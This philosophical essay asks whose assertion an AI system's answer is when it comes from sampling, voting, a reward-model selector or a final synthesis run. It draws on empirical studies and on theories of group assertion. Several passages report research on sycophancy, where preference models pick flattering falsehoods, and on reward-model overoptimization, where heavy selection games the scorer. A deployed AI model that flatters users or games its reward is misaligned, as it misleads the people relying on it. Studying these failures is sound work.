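The formula works for any score, whatever the score measures. In practice, selectors measure quite different things.

In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model, which they called a verifier, to estimate whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. They used it to rank 100 solutions to each problem. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) did slightly better with the verifier than a model with 175 billion parameters did without it. But accuracy began to fall when the verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from, presumably because larger pools contained more wrong solutions that happened to score well.

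A preference model predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Engineers train it on human choices between pairs of replies, so a high score predicts approval, and it reflects truth only to the extent that people prefer true replies. People often call both preference models and learned verifiers "reward models".

For programs and formal proofs, the selector can be ordinary software. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call a proof checker an oracle because a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, are imperfect because a wrong program can pass. They also distinguish rankers, which pick the best candidate even if all of them are bad, from verifiers that judge each candidate separately and can reject them all.

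The selector can also be the model that wrote the candidates. In universal self-consistency, which Xinyun Chen and colleagues at Google introduced in 2023, the system puts all the samples into one prompt and asks the model to pick the one most consistent with the rest. This extends something like a vote to essays and programs.

In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes using several of these methods. Its researchers sampled many independent lines of reasoning and chose among them by a vote, by asking a second copy of Claude to check the work, or with a learned scoring model. With 256 samples and the scoring model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on the science questions of GPQA. The model available to customers at the time did not do this. When Anthropic announced its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a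 benchmark of real software problems, from a system that made several attempts at each problem, discarded any that broke the existing tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick from the rest. This raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%.

Anthropic credits all these scores to Claude, although a separate model made the final choice of which attempt counted. This is weak evidence about whose assertion the answer is, because a benchmark result has to be credited to something. It does show that a company can use a selector and still find it natural to attribute the answer to the model that wrote it.

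### How much of a false answer comes from the selector

The closest tests of this view are experiments that change only the selector and keep the model that writes the replies fixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports one on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A version of Claude 1.3 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 picked the best of up to 32. The researchers then repeated the selection with the same preference model, but added a short exchange to the start of its input in which the user asks for truthful replies and the assistant agrees. The replies it picked were consistently less sycophantic. The added exchange was not in Claude 1.3's input, so the difference came entirely from the selector.

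Compared with taking a single sample and using no selector, the original preference model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. They call its overall effect mixed.

In a harsher test, they collected 266 common misconceptions and had the writer produce 4,096 replies to each, with instructions to agree convincingly with a user who held it. On the hardest misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the preference model still picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An idealised selector that always chose a truthful reply when one existed picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. In those cases the 4,096 replies apparently contained no correction, so the failure came from the writer. The preference model accounted for the other 50 percentage points. Whether such a falsehood could be a lie is a separate question that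 depends on what the system believes.

The writer had instructions to mislead, so these figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary chatbots flatter people. But the writer may also contribute much of the flattery in ordinary use. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in open models including SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu, and found that it arises mainly while a model learns from large amounts of text and from example replies, and that training on human preferences plays a secondary role. A selector for such a model would have many flattering candidates to choose from, whatever its own bias.

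### What happens under very heavy selection

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how selection goes wrong as $n$ grows. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. A small model then picked the best of up to 60,000 replies, and the gold model scored the pick. As $n$ increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. It closely followed

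$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Past $d = \alpha/\beta$, the selected reply is worse on average than a single random one. They chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

A larger reward model, or one with more training data, gave better results. Making the writer larger made much less difference. The larger writer started from a higher score and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the small reward model overestimated its replies by almost the same amount. The errors of large votes supported the view that the answer is the model's own, because they were the model's errors. By the same reasoning, these results support the view that the answer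 belongs to the selector, because the errors that heavy selection adds depend on the selector and hardly at all on the writer.

More data improves a selector only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and fitted the best gain each could achieve to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That 500-fold increase in data raises the square root by only about 40%.

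Gao and colleagues measured quality by a stand-in for human taste, but the share of correct answers can fall in the same way. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, answer questions from three benchmarks up to 512 times each. They compared an ordinary reward model with a selector that scores only how typical an answer looks. To build the selector, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on Llama's usual answers to school mathematics problems, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of $n$ and at $n = 512$.

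| Selector | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Typicality only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both combined | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the typicality score selected a correct answer for 22.1% of the questions, so the pool contained a correct answer for at least that many. The reward model passed over nearly all of these correct answers. The typicality score did better even though it was trained without information about which answers were correct. It seems to work by pulling the choice back toward the writer's usual answers, as a vote does, so its picks don't fit well with the idea that the position belongs to the selector.

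Collapses like this seem to be uncommon. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt, and found few clear declines, all in code generation. A pool of 32 cannot rule out a decline at 512, though. They also found that the format of the selector's input can matter. One reward model scored 128,000 answers to the MATH-500 problems. When it was given each problem together with the answer, accuracy peaked at $n = 64$ and did not clearly fall after that. When it was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ and had dropped by six percentage points at $n = 256$. Replacing the problem with a placeholder, instead of leaving it out, removed most of the drop, which suggests that the drop came largely from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing information.

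### When wrong answers pass the test

Some wrong programs pass unit tests, even though the tests have no preferences to exploit. Stroebl and colleagues had models write many programs for each task in two standard benchmarks, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran much more thorough tests on them. Among the programs they kept, those from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. More sampling cannot fix this, because it produces more wrong programs that pass as well as more right ones. If a program with a hidden bug does more harm than a working one does good, it can be best not to sample from a weak model at all.

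Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that picks at random among the candidates that pass. If the writer is right with probability $p$, and the test passes right answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, then as the number of samples grows the chance of returning a right answer approaches

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

The answer's reliability depends on both the writer and the test. Suppose the writer is right 10% of the time and the test passes every right program and 10% of wrong ones. The limit is then 53%. A test that passes only 1% of wrong programs raises it to 92%. With the original test, a writer that is right 30% of the time raises it to 81%.

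The model that writes the programs also affects how often the tests pass a wrong one. On the benchmark HumanEval, Iyengar found that the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found, because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, so fewer of its passing programs are wrong even though its mistakes are harder to catch.

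When language models act as judges, they often miss the same errors. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight judges on answers to MATH-500, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one barely changed the results on MATH-500, but raised them by as much as 4.8 percentage points on GPQA.

A right answer can come with bad reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking, which looks at final answers, with marking by hand, and found a gap that persisted however many samples the system drew. A selector that checks only the final answer does not check the argument the user reads above it.

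### Does choosing words make them one's own?

These experiments show that a selector can strongly influence what the user reads, but influence is not enough for assertion. Suppose the system rolled a ten-sided die to choose among the trajectories, and the roll picked one that ended in C. The user would read C because of the die, but nobody would say that the die had asserted it. Soft best-of-n with a very large $\lambda$ is roughly this system. So anyone who holds this view has to explain what a selector does that a die doesn't.

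Reliability alone can't make the answer the selector's assertion. A proof checker is the most reliable selector, since everything it passes is proved. But it would pass a correct proof of any theorem, and it has no opinion about the one in question. When a mathematician publishes a theorem with a machine-checked proof, she asserts the theorem, and the check is part of her evidence.

Neither the die nor the proof checker selects an answer because of what the answer says. The newspaper editor also runs the letters page, where she prints the liveliest letters, including some she thinks are wrong. When she picks an editorial, its position becomes the paper's because she picks it as the view the paper will endorse. She picks letters because they are worth reading, so their positions don't become the paper's.

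A preference model is closer to an editor choosing letters for a newspaper's letters page. In the experiment with misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model scored the persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time, but it usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply. If the scores were opinions about the misconception, those opinions would have changed depending on how much the correction explained. More plausibly, the scores measured how good a reply looked, which depended only partly on whether it was true.

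The minister can also reject all three drafts or cross out a sentence, while a best-of-n ranker has to return one of the candidates unchanged. Best-of-n can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was in a single run, so it can't return an answer the model would never write. And as Gui and colleagues point out, only the order of the scores matters. Suppose a learned verifier gives A a 2% chance of being correct, B 3% and C 5%. The system returns C as a flat statement, even though the verifier gives it a 95% chance of being wrong.

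Defenders can reply by restricting the view to selectors that pass only what they judge to be true. A learned verifier with a high threshold would qualify, and so would a language model that works through a candidate and accepts it as correct. This improves the view because such a selector could meet at least two of the four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief, since its verdicts may be accurate and the system uses them.

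Coherence is harder, because most verifiers evaluate one candidate at a time and so can accept two answers that contradict each other. In Iyengar's data for MATH-500, a single judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so it must often have accepted both a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. A judge that accepts both 147 and 735 has not chosen between them. The next step does that by comparing their scores or picking one at random, which takes no more understanding than counting votes.

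A judge that reads all the candidates together avoids this problem, so it is the best case for the view, though how well it supports the view depends on its instructions. In universal self-consistency, the model is asked which response agrees best with the others, and it can answer correctly while treating the majority as mistaken. The judge in *PoTRE* was told to trust its instinct and pick one, which comes closer to deciding what is true. If the judge is the same model that wrote the candidates, this view and the previous one are nearly the same: C is the model's answer after it has seen the alternatives, even if A is the one it gives most often. If the judge is a different model, the two views differ, and it seems right to say that one model wrote C and the other concluded that C was true.

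But a judge that concludes C is true has not thereby told the user so. The minister reads out the draft she picks, whereas the judge may output only "Response 7", which a program uses to look up and display the seventh trajectory. If the judge has asserted anything, it is that the seventh response is the best of the ten, and the user never sees that claim. An engineer could have the judge write the reply to the user itself, but then it would be a writer and no longer just a selector.

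## The view that one conversation or final writer speaks, and the other samples are its thinking

If the judge writes the reply itself instead of outputting "Response 7", the main objection to the selector no longer applies. The last run produces the words the user reads, and it can write something that no trajectory contained, as it did with D.

This also suggests a simple account of the ten trajectories, by comparison with a person thinking before she answers. Suppose someone asks Maria what year her parents married. She thinks 1973, then remembers that her brother was born in 1972 and that the wedding came first, and says "1971". She hasn't contradicted herself, because 1973 was only a thought on the way to her answer.

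Similarly, the user types a question into one conversation and gets one reply. The answers A, B and C never appear there, so they have the same standing as Maria's 1973. People already treat a model's reasoning text this way. If a model writes "perhaps x is 4" partway through its reasoning and then answers 6, nobody faults it for the 4. Defenders of the view can ask why it should matter whether the system thinks in one long run or in ten shorter runs and a final one.

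### How the final run works

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HEAVYSKILL*, set out a typical procedure. A model first produces $K$ trajectories independently, each from the question $q$ alone. Ten or more long reasoning texts would often exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the system trims them. It also shuffles them, so that the final run doesn't favour whatever comes in a particular position, and joins them into one prompt. A further run then continues that prompt:

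$$y_1, \dots, y_K \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q), \qquad z \sim \pi_\phi\big(\cdot \mid q,\, C(y_1, \dots, y_K)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model that writes the trajectories, $C$ is the trimming, shuffling and joining, and $\pi_\phi$ is the model that writes the final text $z$. The two models are often the same. A vote uses only the $K$ final answers, but $z$ can depend on anything that remains after the trimming, so a final run can reach D by using one good step from a trajectory that ended in the wrong answer.

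In *HEAVYSKILL*, the prompt also tells the final run to examine each line of reasoning critically instead of following the majority, to work out the answer afresh if every attempt looks wrong, and to give the user only the answer, without the comparison behind it. *OPE* (2026) uses a similar prompt, which calls the earlier runs "thinkers" and warns that the correct answer may come from very few of them or from none. The final run may re-think the problem only if it realises that none of them got it right.

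### What the final run adds to a vote

Wang, Guo and colleagues compared the final run with a vote over the same trajectories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 16 trajectories per problem. BeyondAIME and HMMT are sets of competition mathematics problems. Each figure for the final run is an average over four attempts at writing the answer.

| Model | BeyondAIME, vote | BeyondAIME, final run | HMMT, vote | HMMT, final run | GPQA Diamond, vote | GPQA Diamond, final run |
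|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 73.0 | 82.5 | 86.7 | 95.0 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 70.0 | 68.3 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 46.0 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 45.8 | 66.7 | 67.2 |

GPT-5 Thinking gained 9.5 points on BeyondAIME, but the other two models did slightly worse there with a final run than with a vote. On HMMT, the small model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 90.0% with a vote to 85.0% with a final run. HMMT has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to one or two problems each. Still, a final run clearly doesn't guarantee an improvement.

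The final run often gives a correct answer that most of the earlier runs missed. Wang, Guo and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt 10,000 problems 16 times each and then write final answers. Among the problems that fewer than half of the runs had solved, the final run solved more than 500 and failed on about 1,400. Among those that most runs had solved, it did worse on only about 30.

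It is harder to tell how often a final run finds an answer that no trajectory reached. Wang, Guo and colleagues compared the share of problems that at least one trajectory solved with the share that at least one of the four final answers solved. They write that the second share was higher in nearly half of their trials, but they seem to be counting ties. On AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, HMMT and GPQA Diamond, it was strictly higher only once, by one HMMT problem. On a set of olympiad problems, it was higher for two of the five models, at 88.0% against 85.3% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 84.5% against 81.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. Both models must have solved some problems in the final stage that all their trajectories missed. There could be more such cases than the totals show, since the final runs might solve one problem that every trajectory missed and fail on another that a trajectory solved.

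*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* tested this by collecting eight wrong attempts at each AIME 2025 problem and showing them to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model still wrote the correct answer 32.9% of the time, though none of the attempts contained it. Without the attempts, it was correct 71.7% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 17.2% after reading wrong attempts and 51.5% without them. The test exaggerates the usual harm, because real systems rarely face eight wrong attempts at a problem the model could have solved alone. But it shows that a final run can produce an answer found in none of the samples, and that reading wrong samples can keep the model from an answer it would otherwise have reached.

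In Ma and Zhang's data, the correct answer appeared in at least one of the 16 runs 87.7% of the time, which is 9.3 points more often than it won the vote. A final run that only endorsed an existing answer could therefore improve on the vote by at most 9.3 points. Any further gain would have to come from new reasoning.

### Products that sample and products that delegate

Doshi's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (December 2025) announced that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use a mode that explores several hypotheses in parallel. The mode scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, when it could run code. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports 84.6% for the February 2026 version, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Those two systems differ in more than parallel reasoning, so the gap doesn't show how much parallel reasoning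 contributes.

According to the same page, Lisa Carbone, a mathematician at Rutgers University, used Deep Think to review a specialised paper in high-energy physics and infinite-dimensional algebra. A user in that position would naturally say "Deep Think found a problem in section 3", however many attempts came before the reply. The view is meant to justify this ordinary way of talking.

OpenAI's guide *Multi-agent* describes a different arrangement for developers, in which a root agent hands parts of a task to subagents, waits for their results and writes the final answer. Each subagent has its own context, meaning the text it has received and written so far. In an example from OpenAI's *multi agent*, a guide that uses GPT-6 Astra, two subagents are each assigned the notes for one software release. The main agent then combines their findings in a summary, with instructions not to invent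 missing details.

The final writer's relationship to the earlier runs differs between the two designs. When ten runs attempt the same mathematics problem, they produce competing answers, and the final run can check any step it doubts because it has the whole problem in front of it. The main agent in the release-notes example, however, may have read neither set of notes. If one subagent reports that a setting has changed its name, the main agent passes this on because the subagent said so, much as someone repeats what a colleague told her about a meeting she missed. It would be odd to call the subagent's report one of the main agent's passing thoughts, because the report is its only source for part of the answer rather than a rejected option.

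Some designs are mixed. *HEAVYSKILL* includes written instructions that an agent can follow on its own. They suggest giving the same problem to several subagents and having one try algebra and another geometry. These attempts are still alternatives, since each is supposed to solve the whole problem. The case for treating earlier runs as thinking is therefore strongest for products that sample and much weaker for those that delegate.

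### Chalmers on threads

A conversation can be the speaker only if it is the kind of thing that could say something. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation.

Chalmers introduces quasi-beliefs to avoid having to settle whether language models have real beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, under a suitable scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists give the same condition for belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new term. The condition is easy to meet. In a passage quoted by Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers allows that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can be interpreted as believing that an apartment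 occupies a certain space. So finding a quasi-believer in D would not show that anything has a mind, but it would at least help to say which part of the system the user is dealing with.

Chalmers considers several candidates for what a user is talking to. The model is a poor candidate because it is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one server may handle many conversations at once and one conversation may move between servers. A virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation on whatever hardware, avoids those problems. But a company can switch models partway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation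 so far from the one before.

Something can be real without having a fixed location. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* cites Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on many machines around the world. Customers can put things in the cart and find them there later, and people still regard it as real.

The definition of a thread fits an ordinary chat, where each step has one predecessor. Synthesis is more complicated because the question goes to ten instances, and all their outputs go to an eleventh. The thread seems to split into ten, since each instance continues the same conversation, and then to merge, since the final run receives text from all of them. Chalmers describes the link between one instance and the next as roughly memory. If threads can merge, the final run remembers ten lines of thought, as this view requires. Otherwise, there are ten short threads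 and an eleventh that starts by reading their outputs.

### Birch's objection and the reply from characters

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on consciousness, denies that anything persists through a conversation and calls the impression of a lasting partner in it an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his argument at length. A company may process one step of a conversation in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. Many models also send different inputs to different, separately trained parts. Only a written record connects the steps, and Birch thinks that is far too little to make them the mental life of one individual. Similarly, a patient whose doctor leaves has a new doctor, even if the successor takes over with the clinical notes.

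Synthesis makes this objection more pressing. An ordinary chat has gaps between replies, and synthesis adds one within a single reply, between the ten trajectories and the run that reads them.

Keeling and Street respond first that two copies of a model are not like two doctors. If the successor had exactly the same memories and dispositions as the first doctor, the notes would no longer be the only connection between the two doctors. They concede that this doesn't cover cases where a company switches to a different model. Their more general reply is that the speaker is a character that exists in the exchange between user and model, whereas Birch looks for the speaker inside the machinery.

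Keeling and Street rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which lets us describe what happens more briefly than a full physical account would and still predict it well. For an interpretationist such as Dennett, beliefs are patterns of this kind. Keeling and Street don't count the characters in a two-player game of Dungeons & Dragons as extra minds, even though others can predict the characters' behaviour from their apparent beliefs, because the players' own beliefs and wishes explain the game at least as well. They argue that a language model, by contrast, has no unified psychology of its own behind the assistant it plays, so the assistant's beliefs explain what nothing else does.

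The character is also not just a projection by the user. Two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can ask it and find out. In the film *Cast Away*, by contrast, a stranded man talks to a volleyball he calls Wilson. If his brother joined him, the two would have no reason to agree on what Wilson wanted, since nothing the ball does could correct either of them.

This reply lets the view account for a plain vote, which it otherwise could not do. If the system counts answers and returns A, no final run writes the reply, so there is no final writer. But the user still gets A in the conversation, from what looks like the same assistant as before. Keeling and Street's character could be the speaker of A, C and D, whatever process produces them.

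The problem with this reply is that it makes the trajectories irrelevant. Keeling and Street locate the character's mental states in the shared conversation, and the ten trajectories are not part of it. Like the servers and the sampling procedure, they help produce the character. A person's visual system also processes rival interpretations of a shadow before she sees a cat, and we don't usually call those interpretations her thoughts. So someone who says the conversation speaks can identify the speaker however the samples are combined, but can no longer claim that the other samples are its thinking. That claim requires a final run that reads them.

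On this account, it is also uncertain whether the character believes A. With a count of 4–3–3, another ten samples could easily give B, so "it believes A" would poorly predict what a second user will hear. Keeling and Street can say that the second user is talking to a different character. Congdon has a related worry about quasi-beliefs, which a single prompt can sometimes reverse. Congdon thinks a state that changes so easily looks more like a prediction about what fits the context than a psychological state.

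### Are the other runs really its thoughts?

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, find more connection between the steps of a conversation inside the model than Birch allows. For each token a model processes, it stores sets of numbers that later steps can use. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, predicting the token that follows the first hundred or so involves about 64,000 of these sets, each containing 128 numbers. Some carry information that resembles intentions. When researchers asked Claude to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it", they found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the first word of the new line, and that it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

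They add that sending different tokens through different trained parts of a model does not break these links, which answers one part of Birch's objection. Moving to another server need not break them either, because the new server usually rebuilds the stored numbers from the written conversation, and the same model produces almost identical numbers from the same text. A different model would produce different numbers, so Beckmann and Butlin reject threads that continue through a change of model and prefer virtual instances.

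Their account supports part of the view. When the final run works through the ten attempts before it answers, the same dense links connect that work to the answer, so there is good reason to call it the final run's thinking. The ten trajectories lack this connection to the answer. No run can draw on another's stored numbers, and the final run receives only the trajectories' text. It could rebuild the numbers if the text came in the same context, but here each trajectory follows new instructions and perhaps other trajectories, and the system may have cut part of it. Since a model's processing of each token depends on what comes before, the rebuilt numbers will differ from the originals. Any plan a trajectory had formed but not written down may be lost.

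So one long run differs from ten short ones followed by a final run. When Maria rejected 1973, the same train of thought produced both dates and the reason for preferring one. In synthesis, none of the ten trajectories can respond to another. Each also ends in a complete answer, which could have gone to the user if the engineer had set the system to sample once. The ten trajectories are more like ten people's written attempts than ten ideas that occur to one person.

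A defender of this view might compare the samples to notes. Suppose Maria can't form new memories, and on each of ten days she works on the same problem from scratch and leaves a page on her desk. On the eleventh day she reads the pages and writes a solution. It seems natural to say that she is using her own earlier thinking, because Maria exists throughout, with the same knowledge and habits. In an AI system with ten samples and a final run, only the model's weights last throughout. If they make the samples the speaker's own thinking, then the speaker is the model, not the conversation or the final run. If different models write the samples and the answer, they don't share even the weights.

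Beckmann and Butlin also think it is worth considering whether to identify minds by a model together with a persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant. If all eleven runs share a model and a persona, they might then belong to one individual. But it seems the assistant's conversations with thousands of other people might belong to that individual too. It would then be a much larger speaker than the one the user thought she was addressing.

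*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* describes a method that fits the comparison with thought somewhat better. The system uses the trajectories to briefly train a small addition to the model's weights instead of putting them in the prompt, so the final run sees only the question. The earlier attempts change the model that writes the answer, as past thinking can change a person who no longer remembers it. With eight wrong trajectories for each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen3-4B scored 69.5% this way, more than double its score with them in the prompt. But the trajectories came from other models, so they would still be better described as lessons than as the final run's own thoughts.

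### When the final run is a thinker and when it is a spokesperson

The final run may still be the speaker even if the trajectories are not its thoughts, as long as the answer is its own conclusion. A scientist who reaches a view by reading ten papers she didn't write still asserts that view. But a spokesperson who reads out a committee's finding may have no view on it.

A final run can do very little work. In *KARL*, with ten earlier runs, it took at most 3.7 steps on average. But a short final stage can still involve real judgment, since a reader can sometimes see at once which of ten proofs is sound.

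The final writer can be less able than the model that produced the samples. Wang, Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write final answers from the trajectories of a smaller model that was better at mathematics. Qwen2.5 scores only 12.8% on AIME 2025 by itself, below the smaller model, but the answers it wrote were more accurate on average than the individual trajectories. Much of the answers' content must have come from the smaller model, as one would expect if Qwen2.5 were a spokesperson. But to do better than the average trajectory, Qwen2.5 had to tell good attempts from bad ones, and people can often recognise a good solution that they could not have found.

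Knowing that the trajectories changed the answer also doesn't show whether the final run reached its own conclusion. Qwen3-4B did much worse after reading eight wrong attempts, so on many problems they presumably led it away from an answer it would have reached alone. It may have merely repeated them, or they may have persuaded it. If they persuaded it, the conclusion was still its own, just as a juror who votes to convict because of a bad argument has still reached her own verdict. The accuracy figures can't show which happened. Two tests would help. One is to plant an obvious error in a trajectory's working and see whether the final run detects it. The other is to give the final run ten attempts with their final answers removed and see whether it can still reach an answer.

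The clearest evidence about the final run's role is often the task it is given and what it can check. The main agent in OpenAI's example has to combine two reports without adding to them, so it is close to a pure spokesperson. A final run with the *HEAVYSKILL* instructions has the whole problem, must decide which reasoning is correct, and may reject all of it, so its job is to think, whether or not a given run does it well. The *OPE* prompt falls between these, because it requires a judgment about which attempt is right but discourages fresh work unless all of them fail. In the example of the ten trajectories, such a run might spot the slips and write D, or settle on A and tidy up the wording, and the user would see the same kind of confident paragraph either way.

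Some systems give the final writer more control. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes one built for puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule. Five runs write notes on what the rule might be, and another run reads the notes and writes a program that applies it. None of the five proposes a finished answer, so the writer has no earlier conclusion to relay. In a second version, if the program fails on the example grids, the writer can start new runs to look for a different rule. This change raised the share of solved puzzles from 57.5% to 67.25%, with two guesses allowed for each puzzle. It also makes the notes much more like thinking, since the writer can ask for more when it needs them and change direction in response.

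In ordinary synthesis, the ten earlier runs are finished before the final run begins, so it can't query them to clarify their outputs. If the final run only reports, it must be reporting on behalf of someone else. But ten runs that split 4–3–3 among three answers have not agreed on one, so it isn't obvious whose position the final run would be reporting.

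## The view that the whole system asserts, as a committee or company does

Perhaps the final run reports the position of the group. Committees often arrive at positions that none of their members held. Suppose three people are hiring, and each has a different favourite. They settle on Dev, everybody's second choice, and the chair writes to the dean that Dev is the strongest candidate. The committee has then said something that none of its members believes. Similarly, the composite system, made up of the model, the sampling procedure and the combining rule, might assert D although none of the ten trajectories reached it.

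The whole system also has better grounds for A than any single run does, which matters if an assertion calls for good grounds. The four runs that ended in A had no access to one another, so none of them could treat the agreement of the other three as evidence. Voting can raise accuracy considerably without improving any single run.

Being more reliable than a single sample can't be enough to make the whole system a speaker, since a network of thermometers is also more reliable than one thermometer and asserts nothing. Defenders of the view need an account of what makes a group a speaker.

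### When a group asserts and no member does

Jennifer Lackey gives the most detailed account in *Group Assertion* (2017), where she distinguishes two ways in which groups assert. In coordinated group assertion, members act together so that they all reasonably intend to convey the same thing by their combined acts. Lackey's example is a stranded tour group whose members spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. By contrast, if the members of a research team write separate parts of an article, the result is only a collection of individual assertions.

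Authority-based group assertion, which Lackey thinks is far more common, works through a spokesperson. A group asserts a claim in this way if the claim belongs to some domain and a spokesperson:

- reasonably intends to convey the claim through the content of what she communicates,
- has the authority to convey information in that domain, and
- does so in virtue of her authority as the group's representative.

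The spokesperson needn't belong to the group or consult it. Suppose the tobacco company Philip Morris hires an outsider and tells her its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. A reporter asks whether smoking causes disease X, which nobody at the company has heard of, and she answers that it doesn't. Lackey holds that Philip Morris has asserted this.

The conditions also explain how the same words can have different speakers. At a company's press conference, a secret whistleblower and a confused spokesperson both announce that smoking causes emphysema. The whistleblower isn't acting as the company's representative, so she speaks for herself and the company can disavow her. The spokesperson is still representing the company, though badly, so the company has made the claim and has to retract it.

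Lackey argues that a group's spokesperson asserts nothing herself, so group assertion isn't just individual assertion by somebody with a special job. When the chair of a philosophy department tells the administration about its hiring plans, she should say whatever best reflects the department's view, even if she has no reason to believe it herself. So she isn't bound by the rule that governs assertion, whether that rule requires knowledge or good grounds. She also doesn't present herself as knowing what she says, and anyone who wants to challenge it should take the matter up with the department. Since an assertion has been made and no individual has made it, the group must be the one asserting.

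Lackey thinks people can authorise a lawyer to speak or even lie for them, but can't authorise anyone to believe for them. A group can therefore assert something that neither it nor its members believe. Similarly, the composite system wouldn't have to believe D to assert it.

But Lackey reaches the opposite verdict about a case very close to a vote. Three committee members each upload a different claim to an automated system, which combines them and publishes a fourth claim as the committee's view before any member has seen it. Lackey counts this as assertion only in an extended sense. Nobody intended to convey the fourth claim, and the members could learn it by reading the report, which would mean the committee learned something from its own assertion.

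The point about learning seems to rule out too much, because executives who watched the press conference would learn of disease X from what Lackey counts as their own company's assertion. The lack of any intention is harder to answer, because a spokesperson meant to convey the claim at the press conference, but nobody did in the automated report.

### Rival accounts of group assertion

Neri Marsili, another philosopher of language, objects that Lackey's conditions don't separate assertion from other ways of communicating. A company might know that its e-cigarette batteries can explode, yet advertise, correctly, that the smoke is safe, intending customers to conclude that the product is safe. The company would convey that conclusion without asserting it, but Lackey's definition counts it as asserted. Similarly, a label that advises customers to use two products together conveys that they work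 better together, and the definition counts that as asserted too.

Marsili would replace the intention to convey with the requirement that the spokesperson explicitly state the claim, present it as true, and commit the group to it. For Marsili, this commitment includes both Peirce's liability to penalties and Brandom's duty to defend the claim. The spokesperson must also have the authority to commit the group, which can depend on more than the topic. For example, a lawyer might be able to speak for a company only at weekends, when the usual team is away.

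The objection seems right. If a system displays "Best guess: 204" after a close vote, it still conveys that the answer is 204, so Lackey's definition would treat the message much like a flat statement. On Marsili's account, a guess doesn't carry the commitment that makes an assertion.

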